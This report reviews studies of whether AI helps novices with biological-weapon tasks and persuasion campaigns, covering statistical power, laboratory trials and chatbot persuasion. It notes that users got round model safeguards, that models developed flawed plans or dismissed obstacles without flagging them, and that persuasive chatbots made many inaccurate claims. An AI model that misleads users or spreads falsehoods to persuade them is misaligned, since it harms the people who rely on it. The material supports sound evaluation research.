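In OpenAI's study, the experts gained more from AI than the students did, but the two groups also used different versions of GPT-4. The experts used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'. The students might have gained as much as the experts if they had used the same version.

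### How large an effect could these trials have missed?

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. Suppose again that 2 per cent of people succeed at a task without AI and 6 per cent succeed with it. A trial with 100 people in each group would find a significant difference only about 30 per cent of the time. To reach 80 per cent, it would need about 375 people in each group.

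RAND compared four teams with eight. Its published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better on the nine-point scale. The trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if AI improved plans by at least about 1.4 points, so it would probably have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was beyond the models' abilities. The low scores of all the plans support that conclusion better than the lack of a difference between the groups does.

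OpenAI acknowledged that even with 100 participants, it could detect only very large effects. A larger study would have cost more and taught more people about biological weapons, and OpenAI deliberately limited the number of participants for the second reason. Studies of dangerous knowledge will probably continue to have fewer participants than is statistically ideal.

### Did OpenAI's strict test hide a warning?

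Whether OpenAI's gains counted as significant also depended on how it adjusted for the number of comparisons. Five measures, five questions and two groups of participants give 50 possible comparisons. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, two or three of these would be expected to count as significant by luck at the usual 5 per cent cut-off. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if luck would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 times, instead of once in 20.

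According to a footnote in the study, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. Critics mainly objected that correcting for multiple tests changed what counted as a significant result, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that even a tiny effect could be disastrous with biological weapons. He also pointed out that a real group could work together for much longer than one participant in an afternoon, and could learn by trial and error.

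The correction greatly reduces a test's power to detect a real effect. Suppose AI raises the average score by 0.8 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), which most researchers would call a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a single test for improvement at the usual cut-off would detect this effect about 87 per cent of the time. At the cut-off for 50 comparisons, the same test would detect it only about a third of the time.

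A strict test makes sense when someone wants to announce a discovery, because a researcher who makes 50 comparisons and publishes the best one will often be publishing luck. But OpenAI was trying to build a "tripwire" that would warn of danger, and it recognised that missing a real danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm. A strict test suits that purpose poorly because it reduces false alarms by making missed dangers more likely.

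The critics still can't treat the footnote as the real result, because picking out total accuracy after seeing that it passes brings back the problem that the correction was meant to solve. It would be better to name one main measure before the trial starts, so that it needs no correction, and to publish the range of effects that fits the data. OpenAI's summary, that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", is also too strong, because a trial that can detect only very large effects can't rule out a moderate one.

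### Novices with newer models

Two years later the evidence looked very different. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check their answers against each other.

After statistical adjustment, novices without AI got about 5 per cent of answers right and novices with AI got just over 17 per cent, about three and a half times as many. The study describes the AI group as 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

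The gains were larger on some of the tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while expert virologists with only the internet scored 22.2 per cent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices' scores rose from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent with AI, while experts scored 31 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. On the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, experts scored 32.5 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favour the novices.

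Some of these figures come from only ten participants, who had no scientific background. They did the multiple-choice and short-answer tests over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes the effect of differences in ability, and collecting many answers from each person makes the average more precise. But ten people are too few to support firm conclusions about novices in general, and some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it.

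The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the novices' score. Many novices had evidently been given good answers and failed to use them. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how much it will help users today, but it also shows how much more they could gain just by learning to use the model better.

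Novices with AI clearly outscored the best model working alone on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8 per cent to 21.1. But a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early. Access to those questions may explain more of the novices' lead than any benefit of combining people with AI.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the control group scored 58.2 per cent and the AI group 53.4 per cent. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, so AI could not help by finding it. This fits the idea that much of AI's value comes from finding the right information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the task is weak evidence either way.

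Participants with AI were more confident than those without it, and their extra confidence was partly justified. When they said they were completely sure, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the control group. Both groups were still badly overconfident. This overconfidence matters because a threat actor has no answer key and might not find out which advice was wrong until something failed.

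Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. This shows that safeguards do little to stop people learning skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The paper's broader conclusion that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use goes too far, because many of the questions were about laboratory methods with ordinary scientific uses. The models had less reason to refuse these questions than requests for help with a weapon.

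### Why higher-scoring plans still fail

Anthropic has tested whether AI helps people write whole plans, since someone can answer separate questions correctly without being able to put a plan together. In its early trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the basic internet or the internet and a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares AI companies' safety tests, each group in the Claude Opus 4 trial had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no such trial at six other developers, though OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic says it could not rule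 out that the model would meaningfully help people trying to acquire such a weapon, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a harder test of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. They had 16 hours of working time. The marking scheme had 96 points and listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

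The 12 people who used Mythos Preview without its safeguards averaged 4.3 critical errors and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 errors. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 over five attempts at doing the task by itself. These comparisons are noisy because the groups were small. In an earlier trial with slightly different conditions, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6.

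Nobody produced a workable protocol. The best had two critical errors, and all but two had at least four. A plan can get most of the available points and still be useless, because every essential step has to be right. If errors were independent and equally likely at each of the 18 essential points, an average of 4.3 errors would mean getting each point right about 76 per cent of the time and all 18 right less than 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8 errors, and at 1.8 the same calculation gives about a 15 per cent chance of a flawless protocol. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative. They show why a large rise in the average score can leave success unlikely, and why the chance of success could then rise steeply as the last few errors disappear.

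In a second trial, ten similar biologists used Mythos Preview to design a complete catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. When a participant proposed an idea that could not work, the model sometimes developed it in detail without pointing out the flaw. Specialists who tested the model separately produced largely feasible scenarios, but Anthropic assumes they could do so without it. Most of these specialists said the model saved them meaningful time, and none rated it as comparable to a world-leading expert.

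Anthropic changed the design in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5. It used five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI, which is closer to how an organised group might work. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan still had critical gaps. The teams estimated the uplift themselves, and people can easily misjudge how they would have done without a tool.

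A defensive exercise in the same report is more worrying. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With so few teams, the ranking means little. The small gap between specialists and generalists both times is more informative, but neither exercise included a group without AI, so nobody can be sure how much the model narrowed the gap.

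The September report also described a test with the company's own science fellows, who were not experts in the field. Graders rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory and operational details. The model tended to present optimistic plans and dismiss real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. These uncaught errors may be the most important reason that the plans fail, because the model's advice is much less useful to someone who can't tell which parts of it are wrong.

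This is only partly reassuring. The participants had a couple of working days, but a determined group might have months to find its mistakes, as Marcus pointed out about the GPT-4 study. Later models may also get better at finding such mistakes.

### What became of the sceptical case

In December 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that AI added much to the risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the four main studies of people using chatbots for help with biological weapons. The MIT classroom exercise had no comparison with the internet. RAND and OpenAI had found no significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but had not given the number of participants or said clearly whether the result was significant. Samples were small, and one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four studies. Peppin and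 colleagues, some of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern about this risk.

Newer studies have superseded the part of this argument about written tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that AI had a large and statistically significant advantage over the internet, and so did Anthropic in its protocol trial. A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), contradicts RAND's 2024 report, arguing from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. That claim is much stronger than anything the controlled trials have shown, since even biologists with doctorates could not get a workable plan from a more advanced model in the time they had.

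Some criticisms of the methods still apply. The internet-only group in Anthropic's Mythos Preview protocol trial had just six people. Deloitte, which graded the 2025 planning trial, had bought Gryphon Scientific the year before, so the evidence still came partly from the same contractor. Zhang and colleagues' study came mainly from different organizations, Scale AI and SecureBio, which makes its similar conclusion more valuable.

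Peppin and colleagues' other main objection, that an attacker needs more than information, has held up better. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps that leads to an attack. OpenAI had reached a similar view after finding that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected. If the information was already available and attacks were still rare, something else was probably holding attackers back. If that obstacle is laboratory skill and AI can't help people acquire it, improving written plans will add little to the risk. Only experiments in a real laboratory, such as a trial conducted by the research organisation Active Site, can test whether this is the case.

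## Does AI help novices carry out laboratory work?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to put into writing. In a laboratory, it includes the hand movements that keep a sample clean and the judgement needed to work out which of ten possible causes ruined an experiment. The best evidence so far on whether AI can make up for a lack of tacit knowledge comes from a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. Novices with AI did no better overall than novices with only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and newer models are more capable than the ones it used.

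### How the Active Site trial worked

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of these, 81 per cent were undergraduates and half came from biology-related fields. The study's "novices" were therefore more often science students than members of the general public.

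All participants took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet-only group. They worked alone on five tasks in a laboratory, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together require many of the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in measuring liquids and an extra exercise in measuring genetic material.

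The researchers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. The internet group could search, read and watch videos, but software on their devices and the network blocked AI tools. Neither group could ask another person for help, even on a forum. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out of the analysis did not change any of the conclusions.

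Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who assessed their work did not know who had it. Couriers collected samples marked with code names and mixed those from the two groups together. Active Site registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, before the trial began. It registered its statistical plan later, but before the analysts learned who was in which group. Registering these choices early stops researchers from picking the most flattering comparison after they see the results. Active Site did lower the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended, but without knowing which group would benefit. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

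### What the main result rules out

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), who did not have AI. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its level without AI, and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval is this wide because only nine people succeeded. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.23, and AI would have appeared to help.

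The trial does rule out a very large benefit. Its results are consistent with AI changing the success rate by anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven. The researchers chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. A gain of that size looks very unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025. The result surprised most of the specialists and skilled forecasters who had tried to predict it, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. Several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

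The trial does not rule out that AI doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people finishing, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state clearly what a small uplift study lacks the power to show, as Hong and colleagues did. If the number of attempts stayed the same, doubling the chance of success would double the expected number of successful attacks.

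### Signs of help along the way

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences between the full groups was statistically significant. The success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
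| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |

The gap in success rates was widest for cell culture, which means growing cells and keeping them alive. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. If AI made no difference, a gap in success rates at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without it (P = 0.025).

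That P value is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers tested only whether AI helped, and a test for a difference in either direction would have roughly doubled the P value. They also compared the groups on several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

Completion is a crude measure because it treats someone who failed at the last step like someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore split four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher success rate on every step except the final one in assembling DNA. This pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed four others, and a few strong participants can raise the figures for every step. In a statistical model based on how far each person got, the probability that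 AI helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single model. It estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is a range that, according to the model, has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value. (The upper end happens to match that of the main result.)

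Pooling the tasks is a sensible way to get more information from a trial in which few people finished. But the researchers chose to do it after seeing how few had finished, when it is easy to drift towards the analysis that gives the more interesting answer. The estimate of 1.42 therefore deserves less trust than if the analysis had been in the registered plan. Hong and colleagues got broadly similar overall estimates from several other models, which is some reassurance. The estimate also averages over easy and hard tasks, although an attacker would have to complete the hard ones too.

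Smaller studies are inconclusive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to carry out a common three-day procedure. None had worked in a biology laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. A specialist also helped participants who got stuck. In early runs, instructions from a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that did not have one.

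*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift. In contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the report doesn't give the success rates or compare these novices with novices who had no AI. The heavier users may also have succeeded more because they were trying harder. In the Active Site trial, heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

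### Missing skill or wrong advice?

The Active Site trial seems at first to show how much tacit knowledge matters. One of the models available to participants, OpenAI's o3, had beaten 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and Zhang and colleagues found that models of the same generation greatly improved novices' written answers. In the laboratory, the benefit almost disappeared. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

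"Tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a whole procedure without missing steps takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only the basic skills, so society should not count on inexperience for protection. They also point out that about 7,500 students, some still at school, take part in a synthetic biology competition each year.

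Students in a competition usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so they are not a very good model of someone working alone and in secret. The trial provides better support for part of the argument. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But fewer than one in five of that group succeeded at either of the other core tasks.

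Much of the difficulty in assembling DNA was in planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. They first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what participants had chosen.

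In the AI group, 60 people requested materials and 12 succeeded at the task. Rodriguez and colleagues recorded what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people used the wrong pieces, four used the right pieces with the wrong method, and 29 had a combination and method that could have worked. The original analysis had coded 56 of the 60 as requesting the correct materials, which suggested that 44 people knew what to use but lacked the skill to use it. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct.

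This raises the success rate for the hands-on part of the task from 12 out of 56 (21 per cent) to 12 out of 29 (41 per cent). Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 would have failed however skilled they were.

The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice, so the models, rather than the novices, account for a good part of the disappointing result. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently got this task wrong. AISI's tests are also consistent with this, because models of that period could find the genetic information for a design but struggled to put the pieces in the right order.

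Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 people failed with a combination that could have worked. The 41 per cent figure is probably too high for novices in general. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper estimate, and people who got the right answer from a model may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The internet group succeeded at this task about as often as the AI group, so the wrong answers don't show that AI made anyone worse off.

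The distinction matters because developers can improve a model's advice much faster than people can gain years of experience. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The 2025 models were also much less reliable when someone asked a question badly, as novices often do.

By a rough calculation, if all 60 people had used a workable combination and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32 per cent of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group.

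The reanalysis assessed the 2026 models' advice, but nobody has run a trial in which novices use that advice in a laboratory. Someone with the right pieces might misread the next instruction, or get stuck at a later step where the models are still weak. Assembling DNA was also only one of the three core tasks, so better advice on it would not have been enough to produce a finished virus. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason to expect a larger effect from newer models.

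Even a new trial of the same kind would leave out some of an attacker's problems. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker could ask strangers for help, work for longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the participants could not do. An attacker might also be more determined than a student paid by the hour. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more.

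### Are novices the right people to test?

People with some training may be more of a worry than novices. They know what to ask, notice wrong answers, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that a model can supply, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. If governments wait to act until novices succeed in a trial, trained people may already have had dangerous help for some time. Past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in the sciences, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

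Novices far outnumber experts, so a small gain for novices can matter as much as a large gain for experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they could. A country of 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, would contain about 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous experts. For experts to account for as many extra attacks as novices, AI would have to add 1,500 times as much to an expert's chance of success as to a novice's. If it added 15 percentage points for each expert, adding 0.01 points for each novice would lead to as many extra attacks overall, and no affordable trial could detect so small a gain.

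These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out everyone between novice and expert. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. A decade at that rate produces more than a million such people. The calculation also assumes that AI raises novices' chance of success. If an attack requires five difficult steps and AI gets a novice past only two, the novice still fails, but a graduate who was stuck on those two may now succeed. An expert's attack might also do more damage, but that affects severity rather than likelihood.

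Novices are worth testing because there are so many of them, but testing people with partial training would provide an earlier warning, and there seem to be no public laboratory trials of this group. METR expects such trials to be substantially harder. Experts are more difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. These trials also need closer oversight because their results could be dangerous.

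Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so two small groups of experts may be badly matched. One solution is to compare each person's performance on one task with AI and a similar task without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices. However, the tasks must be equally difficult, and what someone learns from AI during the first task may help them with the second.

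### How quickly do results go out of date?

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, in fields including biology, cybersecurity and education, in July and August 2025. The interviews revealed nine difficulties with these studies, including the familiar problem of keeping the control group from using AI. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and they get better at it over time.

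Paskov and colleagues judged that eight of the nine problems had already arisen in trials in other fields, though AI often made them worse. The exception was that the treatment can change during the study, because developers update their models and safety filters. In Active Site's trial, for example, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, six weeks after the trial began, and to a new version of Claude eleven days later. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed version of a model throughout, but their results will then apply to a model that many people have stopped using.

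The interviews also suggest that the public evidence is incomplete. The interviewees discussed 16 studies and did not expect to publish three of them because of security or commercial concerns. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, although companies run some of the most relevant trials. Two members of the interview team also worked on the Active Site trial, so the paper is not a fully independent view of the field.

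Laboratory trials are slow even when nothing goes wrong. According to METR, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they cannot wait for a trial of each model.

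METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker benchmarks that companies can use for every release. If benchmark scores rise but novices' laboratory results don't, policymakers would know not to infer too much from the scores. Finding people who can run a large trial well is harder than funding one. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark.

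The proposal works only if companies can correct their mistakes. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards that day. But it can do nothing about copies people have already downloaded, which is a serious exception now that downloadable models score almost as well as closed ones on most biology tests. METR also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

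No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public yet, so the best laboratory evidence about novices concerns models that are more than a year old. Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones because novices will probably do at least as well with later models as with earlier ones. Their failure with the models of 2025 is therefore weak evidence that they would still fail today.

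## Would AI help someone run a persuasion campaign?

AI would help, though probably less than the best-known experiments suggest. In those experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot moves political opinions by several points on average, which is more than skilled human persuaders manage. But most people will never have a long political conversation with a propagandist's chatbot, and when researchers slipped persuasion into everyday chats, opinions barely moved. AI may help a campaign most by reducing its labour costs.

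### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. A randomly chosen control group often chats about something neutral instead. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the persuasion group averages 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is ten percentage points.

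An average shift of ten points could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not necessarily mean that one person in ten changed sides. Some studies instead report the share of people who support a policy, also in percentage points, so "ten points" can mean different things in different papers.

Researchers also need a group that hears from a person or reads something a person wrote, to find out whether AI adds anything. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of chatbot conversations for typically leaving this group out. They also criticise OpenAI for judging its o1 model mainly by how persuasive raters thought its messages were, because these ratings rarely match how much a message changes minds.

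To test whether a change lasts, researchers contact the same people weeks or months later and ask the question again. They still need the control group, because opinions also change for other reasons. They also have to check that the people who reply resemble those who don't.

Much of the early work tested single pieces of text. Goldstein and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI-written propaganda could be as persuasive as propaganda written by people, as *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) recounts. This suggested that a propagandist could leave the writing to AI with little loss of persuasiveness. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved and conversation persuades people more than text alone.

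### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average persuasive set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

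The researchers then tested what made the models more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or moral appeals did. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added about 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

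Extra training could matter more. The researchers used over 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A group with modest resources might therefore be able to build a persuasive chatbot that no company can monitor or switch off.

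Matz and colleagues, however, found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The two teams defined personalisation differently, which may explain some of their disagreement over how much it matters. Goldstein and Sastry report that GPT-4 persuaded people as well as human opponents did in debates studied by Salvi and colleagues.

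Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The set-ups they estimated to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points. In those set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

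The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models pushed to produce more facts may run out of true ones. Audiences could still be misled, since a propagandist has no reason to mind the errors.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In 2025 Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that chats of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, but one of the researchers told Scientific American that the shift was a couple of points. Even a couple of points is more than campaign advertisements usually achieve. The effects were larger when chatbots argued about elections with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

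The largest shift came on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, PsyPost reports, and the effect of the chats fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence. A propagandist might therefore shift opinion further with the same effort in a local vote than in a presidential race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbots were inaccurate here too, especially when they argued for right-wing positions.

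### Can AI beat skilled persuaders?

A propagandist who can already hire good persuaders needs to know whether AI would do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in typed conversations about British policy. The groups included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. All these groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

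| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but did not significantly improve their results.

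The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This matters for covert campaigns because a fake account that posts 300 words within a second of every reply will not pass for a human for long. If it must slow down to stay hidden, it may persuade no better than a champion debater. That would still be a considerable improvement for an operation staffed by poorly paid clerks, and one model can hold thousands of these conversations at once.

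AI can also persuade people to act. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and human canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years, but typed conversations with strangers may not have suited them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots increased the signing of real petitions by more than ten points. The set-ups that most changed opinions were not the ones that most changed behaviour, so a study that measures only opinions may not predict what people will do.

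When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign to change a country's attitudes over several years would therefore have to be repeated, but one meant to influence a vote could reach people a few days beforehand and would not need a lasting effect.

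### Does manipulation work better than argument?

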